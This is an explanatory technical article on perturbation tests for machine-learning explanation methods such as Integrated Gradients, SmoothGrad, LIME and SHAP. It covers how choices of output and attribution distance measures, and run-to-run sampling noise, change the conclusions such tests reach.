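# Measuring how input and parameter perturbations change model outputs and explanations

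## Models, explanations and the two kinds of perturbation

A perturbation test of an explanation changes either a machine-learning model's input or its parameters, and measures how much the model's output and the explanation of that output change. These tests exist because modern models give predictions without reasons. A neural network that classifies photographs computes its scores from millions of parameters, and nobody can tell the reasons for a classification from those numbers. Explanation methods are meant to supply the reasons, most often by marking the parts of the input that mattered to the prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give the example of a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can then decide whether to trust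 the model.

A wrong explanation can look as convincing as a right one, so researchers have put much effort into checking explanations. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications that propose ways of evaluating explanations by computation, without human subjects, and sorted the proposals into 41 groups. Seven of the groups alter the input and six alter the model. The results of all these tests are hard to interpret, because whether an explanation changes or stays the same, the cause may lie in the explanation method, the model, or the procedure used to measure the change.

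### The model and the explanation function

We write the model as f(x; θ), where x is the input, a list of features such as pixel values, and θ is the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A classifier gives one score per class, but an explanation usually concerns a single class, so for convenience we treat f(x; θ) as one number. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) makes the same simplification.

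The explanation function, Φ(x; θ), takes the model and the input and returns an explanation. For an attribution, Φ returns a score for each feature's contribution to the output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, likewise define attribution methods as functions from a model and an input to a vector of scores. They stress that Φ also has settings, such as a reference input or a noise level, and that changing a setting changes the quantity Φ computes. A perturbation test therefore has to use the same settings before and after the perturbation.

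### Five attribution methods

The input gradient is the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ, each of which is the rate at which the score changes for a tiny change in feature i. It takes little computation, but it can miss a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-feature network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, but the gradient at x = 2 is 0 because the function is flat there.

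Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced as a remedy, starts from a baseline input b, such as an all-black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line from b to x. The score of feature i is (xᵢ − bᵢ) times that average:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(b), a property known as completeness. In the one-feature network, the method gives x the full score of 1.

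SmoothGrad averages the input gradient over many copies of the input, each with different random noise added. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *SmoothGrad* because gradient maps of images look speckled. They got the clearest maps with noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range, and using more than 50 copies hardly changed the maps.

LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin) computes attributions without gradients. It removes random subsets of the words in a text, or greys out random patches of an image, and records the model's output each time. It then fits a linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to samples closer to the original, and uses the linear model's coefficients as the attribution.

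Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. If features join the input one at a time in random order, a feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when it joins. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought LIME and several other methods into a common framework with Shapley values, called SHAP. Calculating the values exactly requires the output for all 2ᵈ subsets of d features, so most software estimates them from a sample.

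### Why there is usually nothing to check against

These methods can disagree even when none of them contains an error. For example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂) rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline input (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). Along the straight line between these inputs, x₁ is always the smaller of the two, so Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. Shapley values give each feature a half, because the output rises only once both have changed from their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues, who discuss this case, concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. On real models the disagreement is large. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean that two methods ranked the features identically).

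Most models have no ground-truth explanation to compare against. Establishing one would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning, as Dembinsky and colleagues point out, and people want explanations because they lack that knowledge. Human judgement is a poor substitute. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, and LIME explained one of its predictions by the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". An annotator asked to mark the relevant words would have marked none of these. But "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation looked absurd because the model had learned to rely on words unrelated to either subject.

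Sundararajan and colleagues looked for an empirical test that would avoid this problem, but every candidate they considered failed to separate artefacts of perturbing the data, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method. They turned to axioms instead, and argued that Integrated Gradients was the natural method to satisfy a reasonable set of them. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) supplied new sets of axioms that do single the method out, though a reader who prefers other axioms can still prefer another method.

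Artificial tasks are the main exception. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses a synthetic visual task whose design determines which parts of the image matter. Researchers can also plant a telltale word in the training text, confirm that the trained model uses it, and check whether it appears near the top of the attribution. The second design is safer because a model can solve a synthetic task in a way its designers did not foresee. Neither design provides a ground truth for a model already trained for another purpose. For such a model, researchers rely on indirect evidence by changing something and checking whether the explanation responds as it should.

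### The general form of the comparison

Let x' be the input after the perturbation and θ' the parameters after it. Almost every test in this literature compares some version of these two quantities:

output change = d_out(f(x; θ), f(x'; θ'))

explanation change = d_exp(Φ(x; θ), Φ(x'; θ'))

The symbols d_out and d_exp denote distances, and the choice of distance can change a test's result. An input test keeps the parameters fixed (θ' = θ) and changes the input, for example by adding faint noise to a photograph or replacing a word with a synonym. A parameter test keeps the input fixed (x' = x) and changes the parameters, by anything from adding slight noise to replacing them all with random numbers. *The Generalizability of Explanations* (2023) names sensitivity to the input and sensitivity to the parameters as the two mainstream ways of evaluating explanations.

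*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) observes that users expect an explanation to remain stable when the input changes slightly, but that it should change a great deal when the model's parameters are randomised, because the model it described no longer exists.

In text, changing a word can alter the explanation indirectly, by altering the prediction. Adding or removing a word also alters it directly, by changing the number and positions of the tokens (the word pieces that receive scores). *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) calls separating these two effects a major challenge. If a sentence grows from eight tokens to nine, some of the change in the explanation comes from the form of the input alone, and a tester could easily attribute it to the model.

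### Four possible outcomes

Either the output moves appreciably or it does not, and the same goes for the explanation.

| | Explanation stays about the same | Explanation moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output stays about the same | The explanation is stable, or two models agree in their explanations as well as their predictions. Bears on stability and on agreement between models. | The explanation is unstable, or two models reach the same prediction in different ways. Bears on stability and on agreement between models. |
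| Output moves | The explanation may not depend on the model's parameters. Bears on dependence on what the model learned. | The explanation responds to the model's behaviour, though perhaps by the wrong amount. Bears on faithfulness. |

None of these interpretations holds automatically. For example, an explanation function that returned the same picture for every image and every model would be perfectly stable but useless.

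If randomising a model's parameters changes its output but not its explanation, that is evidence against the explanation method. The same result can be harmless when the input is perturbed instead. For example, the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has the gradient (w₁, w₂) everywhere, so a gradient explanation correctly stays the same when a change to the input alters the output.

The top right-hand cell has caused the most alarm because an adversary can bring about that outcome deliberately. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) describes attacks that adjust an input until the explanation matches a target the attacker chose. It also describes attacks that adjust the parameters so that the model predicts as well as before but gives misleading explanations, usually for many inputs at once. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) also discusses manipulations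 that change a model's weights while keeping its output roughly the same.

When two models give the same outputs on the tested inputs but different explanations, the cause may be the explanation method or a difference between the functions the models compute. Two networks with different parameters can compute the same function, so that their outputs agree on every possible input. Sundararajan and colleagues hold that the two networks' attributions should then be identical too, a requirement they call implementation invariance. The input gradient and Integrated Gradients meet it because they depend only on the function. Some methods that pass scores backwards layer by layer do not, and if their explanations differ between two such networks, the difference comes from the method. Two models that agree only on a set of test inputs may have different gradients at those inputs, in which case they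 compute different functions.

When a perturbation changes both the output and the explanation, the two changes may still be out of proportion. An attribution implies a prediction of how much the output will change when certain features change, and a measure called infidelity scores the difference between the predicted and observed changes.

### An unstable explanation that is correct

Instability by itself proves little, as a function of one variable illustrates. Let f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(100x). Its graph oscillates rapidly around the line y = x, staying within 0.01 of it. The gradient is 1 + cos(100x).

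At x = 0 the output is 0 and the gradient is 2. At x = 0.0314, which is π/100 to four decimal places, the output is 0.0314, the same as on the plain line, but the gradient is 0. The gradient is exact at both points, although the explanation is very unstable by any ordinary standard. A method that reported the line's slope of 1 at both points would be more stable but wrong about the function's slope there. Subhash and colleagues make the general point that a faithful explanation of a fast-changing function may itself have to change fast.

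An exact gradient can still give a poor prediction of a step's effect. Using the gradient at x = 0 to predict the effect of the step to 0.0314 gives a rise of 0.0628, twice the actual rise.

The same function serves as a parameter test if the height of the ripple is a parameter a, so that f(x; a) = x + a sin(100x). When a falls from 0.01 to 0 with x fixed at 0, the output stays at 0 but the gradient drops from 2 to 1. The two models' outputs differ by at most 0.01 on any input, yet their explanations at this input differ by a factor of two. Finer ripples can make the contrast arbitrarily large. As ε shrinks, f(x) = x + ε sin(x/ε) approaches the plain line, but its gradient keeps oscillating between 0 and 2 over ever shorter distances.

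Real networks behave similarly. Smilkov and colleagues gradually moved an image towards a slightly noisier copy that a person could not tell from the original. The model classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives with respect to the colours of a single pixel fluctuated strongly, even relative to the largest entry of the whole gradient. This is unsurprising for networks built from ReLU units. Their output is continuous but made of linear pieces, so the gradient is constant on each piece and jumps where pieces meet. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the fluctuations were "essentially meaningless", though they allowed that scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision.

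Other methods give steadier scores on the rippled function because they measure something other than the raw gradient. With one feature, completeness requires the Integrated Gradients score to equal f(x) − f(b), so for a fixed baseline input b the score changes by 0.0314, exactly as much as the output. SmoothGrad's stability depends on its noise level. With a standard deviation of 0.03, the ripple nearly disappears and the score changes from 1.011 to 0.989. With 0.001, it changes from 1.995 to 0.005, which is hardly better than the raw gradient. Sarpong and Commey note that averaging signed gradients in this way gives the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model. SmoothGrad is more stable because it explains a smoother function than the one that made the prediction.

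## Choosing a distance for outputs and for explanations

The rippled function had one input feature and one output number, so subtraction was enough to measure both changes. A real classifier returns a score for every class, and an attribution for an image can contain tens of thousands of scores. Many measures reduce the difference between two such lists to a single number, and their results can differ widely. In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) changed two words in a patient's description of heartburn and compared LIME's explanations before and after. Depending on the measure, the similarity between the two explanations ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, where 1 means identical.

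### Measuring the output change

A classifier usually starts by computing a logit for each class, a score that can be any number. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, …, zₖ into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. Suppose the logit of class B is 0. If the logit of class A rises from 5 to 7, the probability of A rises only from 0.993 to 0.999, because it is already close to 1. An equal rise from 0 to 2 would take the probability from 0.5 to 0.881.

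*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes an experiment that looked for the crop of an image a network recognised best. Several crops had probabilities so close to 1 that they were hard to rank, so the experimenters used log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper limit. With two classes, this quantity equals the difference between the logits.

Five measures of output change are common. Let p be the probabilities before the perturbation and q the probabilities after it.

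- Label change: whether the most probable class is a different one after the perturbation.
- Logit difference: the change in z_A − z_B for two chosen classes A and B.
- Probability difference: the change in the probability of one chosen class.
- Total variation distance: ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|, which runs from 0 to 1.
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit.

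With two classes, the total variation distance equals the absolute change in the probability of either class. The table shows the measures for four changes in the probability of class A.

| Probability of A | Label changes? | Change in logit difference | Total variation | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.49 to 0.51 | Yes | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.0008 |
| 0.01 to 0.49 | No | 4.56 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
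| 0.993 to 0.999 | No | 2.00 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| 0.0001 to 0.00000001 | No | 9.21 | 0.0001 | 0.0008 |

Label change is the easiest measure to understand but discards the most information. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, object that it counts a move from 49% to 51% but ignores one from 1% to 49%. They use total variation distance instead. In one of their examples, a language model judged whether one sentence about horses contradicted another, and inserting the word "joyous" moved its prediction by 0.7.

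KL divergence depends on the ratio between probabilities, so it can be sensitive to changes in outcomes that almost never happen. In the table, a fall in probability from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred million has the same KL divergence as a change that flips the label. KL divergence also depends on direction. The move from 0.01 to 0.49 gives 0.62, but the reverse move gives 1.57. Siegel and colleagues preferred total variation for both reasons. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) also switched to total variation, but did so to keep the output change on the same 0-to-1 scale as the explanation score it would be correlated with.

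Small changes in the logits guarantee a small KL divergence, which *DV-Lens* (2026) proves is never more than twice the largest change in any logit. A small KL divergence does not guarantee small changes in the logits, as the last row of the table illustrates, but *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proves a limited bound in this direction. If two models both give every class a probability of at least τ (with τ below 1/3), the squared L2 distance between their logits, averaged over inputs, is at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With τ = 0.01 and a divergence of 0.001, that still allows a logit distance of 2.9. Real models often have much smaller probabilities than 0.01, so the bound guarantees little in practice. Nielsen and colleagues subtract the mean from the logits before comparing them, because adding the same constant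 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The output measure should match the quantity that the explanation function explains. Suppose Integrated Gradients explains the logit of class A, and that logit rises from 5 to 7. By completeness, the sum of the attribution scores must also rise by 2 if the baseline input stays fixed. A tester who measures the change in probability instead will find only 0.006 and may conclude that the explanation is unstable, even though the attribution total rose by exactly as much as the logit.

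*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how language models answer multiple-choice questions, gives reasons for using both logits and probabilities. Logits can reveal that a model component pushes an answer down even when the answer's probability would be near 0 with or without that component. Probabilities can be compared between models whose logits have different scales, and they help distinguish a change specific to one answer from a change across the whole vocabulary. Logit difference can be positive or negative, as *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) points out, whereas KL divergence is never negative. Changes of +2 and −2 on two inputs average to 0, so a tester who wants the average size of the change has to take absolute values first.

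The choice of distance can change a finding about where in a model something happens. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a technique that runs a language model on one prompt, such as "The Louvre is in", and copies some of its internal values into a run on another, such as "The Colosseum is in". The change in output indicates what those values contribute. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) used this technique to locate where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. The effect at the last token of the subject stood out by a ratio of 4.33 when measured by probability, but only 1.22 when measured by logit difference. Corrupting the prompt with Gaussian noise instead gave ratios of 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference.

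### Measuring the explanation change

Let a be the attribution before the perturbation and b the attribution after it, each with d scores.

- L1 distance: Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|.
- L2 distance: √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)², the ordinary straight-line distance.
- Cosine similarity: Σ aᵢbᵢ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), where ‖a‖ is the L2 distance from a to zero. It runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction).
- Pearson correlation: the cosine similarity after subtracting each list's own mean.
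- Spearman correlation: the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σrᵢ²/(d(d² − 1)), where rᵢ is the change in feature i's rank.
- Kendall correlation: the share of feature pairs that both lists put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.
- Top-k overlap: the number of features that are among the k highest in both lists, divided by k.
- Structural similarity (SSIM): a measure for images that combines the means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_ab of the two maps:

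SSIM = (2μ_a μ_b + c₁)(2σ_ab + c₂) / ((μ_a² + μ_b² + c₁)(σ_a² + σ_b² + c₂))

The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Software usually computes SSIM in small windows and averages the results.

Suppose a model's attribution is (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05), and a perturbation changes it to (0.40, 0.42, 0.13, 0.05). The scores differ by 0.10, 0.12, 0.02 and 0, so the L2 distance is √0.0248, or 0.157. The top two features swap ranks, so Σrᵢ² is 2 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Five of the six pairs keep their order, so the Kendall correlation is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The next table also compares the original with two other attributions, one more concentrated on the top feature and one with every score doubled. SSIM is computed with the four scores as a single window and the constants set to zero.

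| Measure | (0.40, 0.42, 0.13, 0.05) | (0.80, 0.12, 0.05, 0.03) | (1.00, 0.60, 0.30, 0.10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 distance | 0.24 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| L2 distance | 0.157 | 0.364 | 0.604 |
| Cosine | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Pearson | 0.89 | 0.90 | 1 |
| SSIM | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Kendall | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | 1 | 1 |

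The first change is total if we compare only the most important feature, but disappears if we compare the set of the top two. It is the smallest of the three changes by L2 distance and the only one that alters the ranking.

L1 and L2 distances depend on the scale of the scores, so doubling every score counts as a large change even though the features' relative importance is the same. L2 gives extra weight to large differences because it squares them. Cosine similarity removes the overall scale. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) chose cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) for this reason, and notes that it equals half the squared L2 distance when both score vectors have an L2 norm of 1. Pearson correlation removes both the scale and any constant added to all the scores.

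Spearman and Kendall correlations compare only the order of the scores, not their sizes. A swap between the two least important features therefore counts as much as a swap between the two most important. In an image map where thousands of pixels have scores near zero, the order of those pixels may be little more than noise, but it can dominate the result. Top-k overlap instead ignores everything below the cut-off, as well as the order above it. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses Kendall for the ranking within individual explanations, because Kendall is more sensitive to local swaps, and Spearman for overall trends. For images it uses SSIM.

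Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, propose a compromise for business data. They argue that a manager cares about a change in the top reason for a decision but not about a swap between the 14th and 15th reasons. They therefore use an L1 distance that weights the feature of rank r in proportion to 1/r. With 20 features, the top five carry 63.5% of the weight, compared with 25% under equal weighting. They divide the distance by the weighted size of the original explanation and subtract the result from 1.

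For the change to (0.40, 0.42, 0.13, 0.05), the weighted formula gives a stability of 0.77, against 0.76 with equal weights. The weighting makes almost no difference here because the formula still measures changes in the features' scores, and a small change was enough to swap the top two features. Văduva and colleagues found that weighted and unweighted stability scores differed significantly in all 24 combinations of dataset, model and training condition they tried, and took this as evidence that the weighted score discriminates better. But a consistent difference shows only that the two scores measure different things, not which of them better separates stable explanations from unstable ones.

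### Sign and scale

Many testers transform attributions before comparing them, and the transformation can matter more than the choice of distance. For example, if a perturbation changes the attributions of two features from (0.5, −0.5) to (−0.5, 0.5), the feature that counted in favour of the prediction now counts against it, and vice versa. The cosine similarity is −1, the lowest possible value, and the L2 distance is 1.41. If the tester takes absolute values first, both lists become (0.5, 0.5), so the L2 distance is 0 and the cosine similarity is 1.

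Ranking features by absolute value, as *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* does, has the same effect. That may be reasonable for finding which features the model used, but it doesn't show a loan applicant whether a high income helped or hurt. SSIM keeps the sign if the maps do, because the covariance can be negative. For this pair SSIM is close to −1, although software and papers often give its range as 0 to 1.

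Rescaling can also reverse which of two changes looks larger. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), which concerns heat maps for image classifiers, rescales every map to run from 0 to 1 before computing any measure. Suppose one perturbation changes an attribution from (0.02, 0.01) to (0.01, 0.02), and another changes an attribution from (5, 1) to (9, 1). The raw L2 distances are 0.014 and 4. After rescaling, the first pair becomes (1, 0) and (0, 1), a distance of 1.41, while both attributions in the second pair become (1, 0), a distance of 0. A model that gives almost no weight to any feature can therefore appear to have a very unstable explanation.

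### Small shifts in images

All the measures above except SSIM treat an image as an unordered list of pixels. They record the same change whether the most important pixel moves one place to the left or to the opposite corner. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* that this has made attributions look more fragile than they are. They found that random noise could appear to damage an explanation as much as an attack designed to damage it, when the change was measured by top-k overlap.

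Their replacement, which they call LENS, allows for small shifts. Let S be the k highest-scoring pixels before the perturbation and T the k highest-scoring pixels after it. Ordinary overlap is the share of T that also lies in S. LENS first enlarges S to include every pixel within w pixels, horizontally and vertically, of one already in S, then computes the share of T inside the enlarged set. A second version enlarges T and computes the share of S inside it. For rank correlations, Kamath and colleagues replace each pixel's score with the average over the surrounding window.

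They tested Integrated Gradients with an attack that tries to displace the top pixels. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), the average top-k overlap after the attack was near 40%. Counting shifts of one pixel as matches raised it above 90%, so most of the displaced pixels had moved only to a neighbouring position. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, with random noise instead of the attack, the overlap was 26%. Allowing shifts of up to three pixels raised it to 71%.

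Widening the window can only raise the score, so some of the improvement is automatic. Two unrelated sets of 1,000 pixels scattered at random over a 224 × 224 image would have an ordinary overlap of about 0.02, but a LENS score of about 0.6 with a three-pixel allowance. Real attributions tend to cluster, which lowers the score expected by chance, but a score of 0.71 means little without knowing how much lower that chance score is. The MNIST result is more persuasive evidence of where the pixels went, because the allowance was only one pixel.

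Kamath and colleagues also showed people pairs of maps, and reported that 70% of responses agreed with LENS and 30% with top-k overlap. The coding favoured LENS, because a response counted for top-k overlap only if the person preferred the original map, while several other responses, including a preference for the perturbed map, counted for LENS. Allowing for shifts makes sense when neighbouring pixels show parts of the same object, but not for a table of customer data, where the column next to "income" could be unrelated to it.

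### When cosine similarity misses a complete change

Cosine similarity can be misleadingly high for maps whose scores are all positive. The lists (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1) have exactly opposite patterns and a Pearson correlation of −1, but their cosine similarity is 0.98 because both consist mostly of the same constant. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested how well different measures match neurons in a network with the concepts they respond to. On one set of neurons, cosine similarity scored 0.90 out of 1, but its score fell to 0.04 after the experimenters added a constant of 1 to every activation. Spearman correlation scored 0.42 both times. The paper recommends Pearson correlation.

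Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, ran into the same problem in a parameter randomisation test. The model, a small network for medical images, divides each image into 196 patches and produces its own map of how much each patch supports a class. A softmax makes all 196 values positive, so patches with similar evidence get nearly equal values. Angelakis replaced all the learned parameters with random ones and compared the maps before and after on 28 images. He did the same for several other explanation methods, including attention rollout, which traces the network's attention weights through its layers, and RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the effect on the output.

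| Explanation method | Cosine | Rank correlation | Top-10% overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

Removing everything the model had learned almost completely changed which patches its own map ranked highest. The top 10% of patches before and after overlapped by only 0.109, close to the roughly 0.10 expected for two unrelated rankings. By cosine similarity, however, the map hardly changed, which would normally count strongly against it. Angelakis concludes that cosine similarity alone is unreliable for smooth, positive maps.

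The choice of measure also changes which method looks best. RISE appears the least dependent on the learned parameters by cosine and the most dependent by top-10% overlap. Angelakis describes Integrated Gradients as the most clearly sensitive to the parameters on every measure, but its maps kept more than twice as much overlap as those of RISE, so the description does not hold for overlap. With 28 images, small differences in the table deserve little weight, but the gap between 0.963 and 0.109 is too large to attribute to the sample. SSIM has a different weakness, involving noisy maps, that matters for the randomisation tests of image explanations.

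### Distances for text

An attribution for a text is often a ranked list of words, and the perturbed text may contain words that the original did not. Spearman and Kendall correlations do not apply directly when the lists have different members. The Jaccard index still works, dividing the number of words the lists share by the number of distinct words in either, but it ignores order. Rank-biased overlap computes the top-k overlap at every depth k and takes an average weighted toward the top of the list. A parameter p between 0 and 1 controls how quickly the weight falls with depth. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) compared the measures on 50,000 reorderings of 50 features and found that rank-biased overlap varied smoothly, while the others gave zero similarity for more than half of the reorderings.

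In the heartburn example, "heartburn" was the top word in both explanations, but only three of the top six words were the same. Rank-biased overlap with p = 0.5 gave a similarity of 0.75, and the Jaccard index over the full lists gave 0.72. The score of 0.10 came from a measure that Burger and colleagues call Kendall's tau distance. Their formula counts the positions where the two lists have different words and is much harsher than the Kendall correlation defined above. If a new word enters at the top and pushes the others down one place, every position differs. Two papers that both report "Kendall" may therefore have used different measures.

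Whether LIME looked stable depended on the similarity measure. Burger and colleagues searched for small edits to symptom descriptions that would reduce the similarity of the explanations to below 50%. They found such edits for 100% of the texts with their Kendall distance, 98% with the Jaccard index, 24% with rank-biased overlap at p = 0.5, and 8% at p = 0.9.

Part of the problem is that an exact-match measure can count the tester's own edit as an explanation change, as when the tester replaces "vomit" with "puked" and the explanation then lists "puked". Burger and colleagues gave partial credit for synonyms, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways. The success rate with the Jaccard index fell from 98% to 8%. But embeddings can give too much credit. Burger and colleagues note that even "good" and "frog" are likely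 to have some similarity, and their scale from 0 to 1 cannot mark "bad" as the opposite of "good".

Free-text explanations have no scores to compare, so testers compare the wording or the meaning. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RobustExplain*, asked four language models to explain why a shop had recommended a product, then altered the customer's purchase history and asked again. They used four similarity measures:

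- keyword overlap, which is the Jaccard index of the nouns, product names, categories and descriptive adjectives in the two explanations (average 0.48);
- what they call semantic similarity, which is the cosine similarity of word counts (0.60);
- BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts shared sequences of words (0.38);
- similarity of length (0.71).

The semantic measure ignores meaning, despite its name. It gives "cheap phone" and "inexpensive handset" a similarity of 0, and "prefers books to films" and "prefers films to books" a similarity of 1. Embedding similarity would handle the first pair better. It uses a trained language model to convert each whole explanation into a list of numbers, then takes the cosine similarity of the two lists. But it may give a high score to two explanations that differ only by a "not", so a tester who cares about reversals has to check for them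 separately.

Zhang and colleagues combine their four measures into a single robustness score of about 0.5, but the measures are not interchangeable. Keyword overlap and word-count similarity had a correlation of 0.72 across explanations, while length had a correlation of at most 0.31 with any other measure. Two explanations of equal length can give entirely different reasons, so including length in the average can make explanations look more stable than their content is.

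### Which measure answers which question

Dembinsky and colleagues found no consensus in the field on which measures to use. A tester can at least choose the measure, the treatment of sign and scale, and any cut-off k before seeing the results, and report a second measure that detects changes the first one misses. Angelakis's cosine figures, for example, would have been misleading without the overlap figures beside them.

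| Question | Suitable measure |
| --- | --- |
| Did the decision change? | Label change |
| How far did the prediction as a whole move? | Total variation distance |
| Did the balance between two classes shift, even though the model was already confident? | Logit difference |
| Did very unlikely outcomes become more or less likely? | KL divergence or logits |
| Did the attribution scores change in size? | L1 or L2 distance on the raw, signed scores |
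| Did the features' relative contributions change? | Cosine similarity, or Pearson correlation if all scores are positive |
| Did the order of importance change? | Spearman or Kendall correlation |
| Would a user who sees only the top k features see different ones? | Top-k overlap, with k equal to the number on display |
| Does the map still mark the same part of the image? | LENS or SSIM |
| Does a written explanation mention the same things? | Keyword overlap |
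| Does it give the same reasons in other words? | Embedding similarity, with a check for reversals |

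## How much an explanation varies when nothing is changed

LIME and sampled Shapley values can give different attributions from run to run on the same input and model. This variation is part of every explanation change measured with them, so a distance above zero between two explanations doesn't show that a perturbation had an effect.

### Why repeated runs differ

LIME draws new random alterations of the input on every run, so the linear model it fits also changes. *S-LIME* (2021) illustrates this by explaining one prediction of a breast cancer model 100 times. It keeps only five features per run, using a form of regression that sets small coefficients to zero, and notes that this raises the chance of selecting spurious features.

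KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose estimator of Shapley values, fits a regression to the model's outputs for a selection of feature subsets. To leave a feature out, it fills in values from a background dataset, often 100 random rows of the training data. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that a different background defines different Shapley values. Some variation would therefore remain between runs with different backgrounds, even if KernelSHAP evaluated every subset. The input gradient involves no sampling, so its baseline variation is zero apart from rounding.

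More samples reduce the noise, but slowly. *SHAP@k* (2023) gives the 95% confidence interval for a sampled Shapley value as the estimate ± 1.96σ/√T, where σ is the standard deviation of the individual samples and T is the number of samples. Halving the interval therefore takes four times as many samples. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023), Yang, Yin and colleagues ran KernelSHAP with five random seeds on 500 restaurant reviews and compared the word rankings from different seeds.

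| Samples per review | Spearman correlation | Words shared by the two top fives | Seconds per review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 2 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3 |
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33 |
| 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123 |

With 25 samples, the mean squared difference between the scores rounded to 0.00 even though the rankings were almost unrelated. The baseline therefore has to use the same distance measure as the test.

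Explanations also vary between runs on tabular data, which has fewer features than reviews have words. Hwang and colleagues used KernelSHAP to explain a neural network that predicted from ten features which borrowers would fall behind on payments. The most important feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. KernelSHAP had a large enough budget to cover all 1,024 subsets of the features, so the variation probably came from the random choice of background rows. Raising the number of background rows from 100 to 1,600 reduced the share of comparisons with a different top three features from 49% to 19%.

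Setting a random seed makes LIME's output reproducible, as *Green LIME* (2025) notes, but the attribution still depends on an arbitrary draw.

### Reading a change against the baseline

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, shows how measuring the variation between repeat runs, with nothing changed, can alter a conclusion. He trained a random forest to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band. He tried six sets of bands on 120 people and measured how much the attribution for age changed. KernelSHAP's median change was 2.4 to 59 times the median difference between repeats. LIME's change exceeded the difference between its repeats for only two of the six sets. With five bands of equal width, for example, LIME's attribution for age changed by 0.0013, which would have looked like an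 effect of the banding if Patel had not also found that repeats differed by 0.0022.

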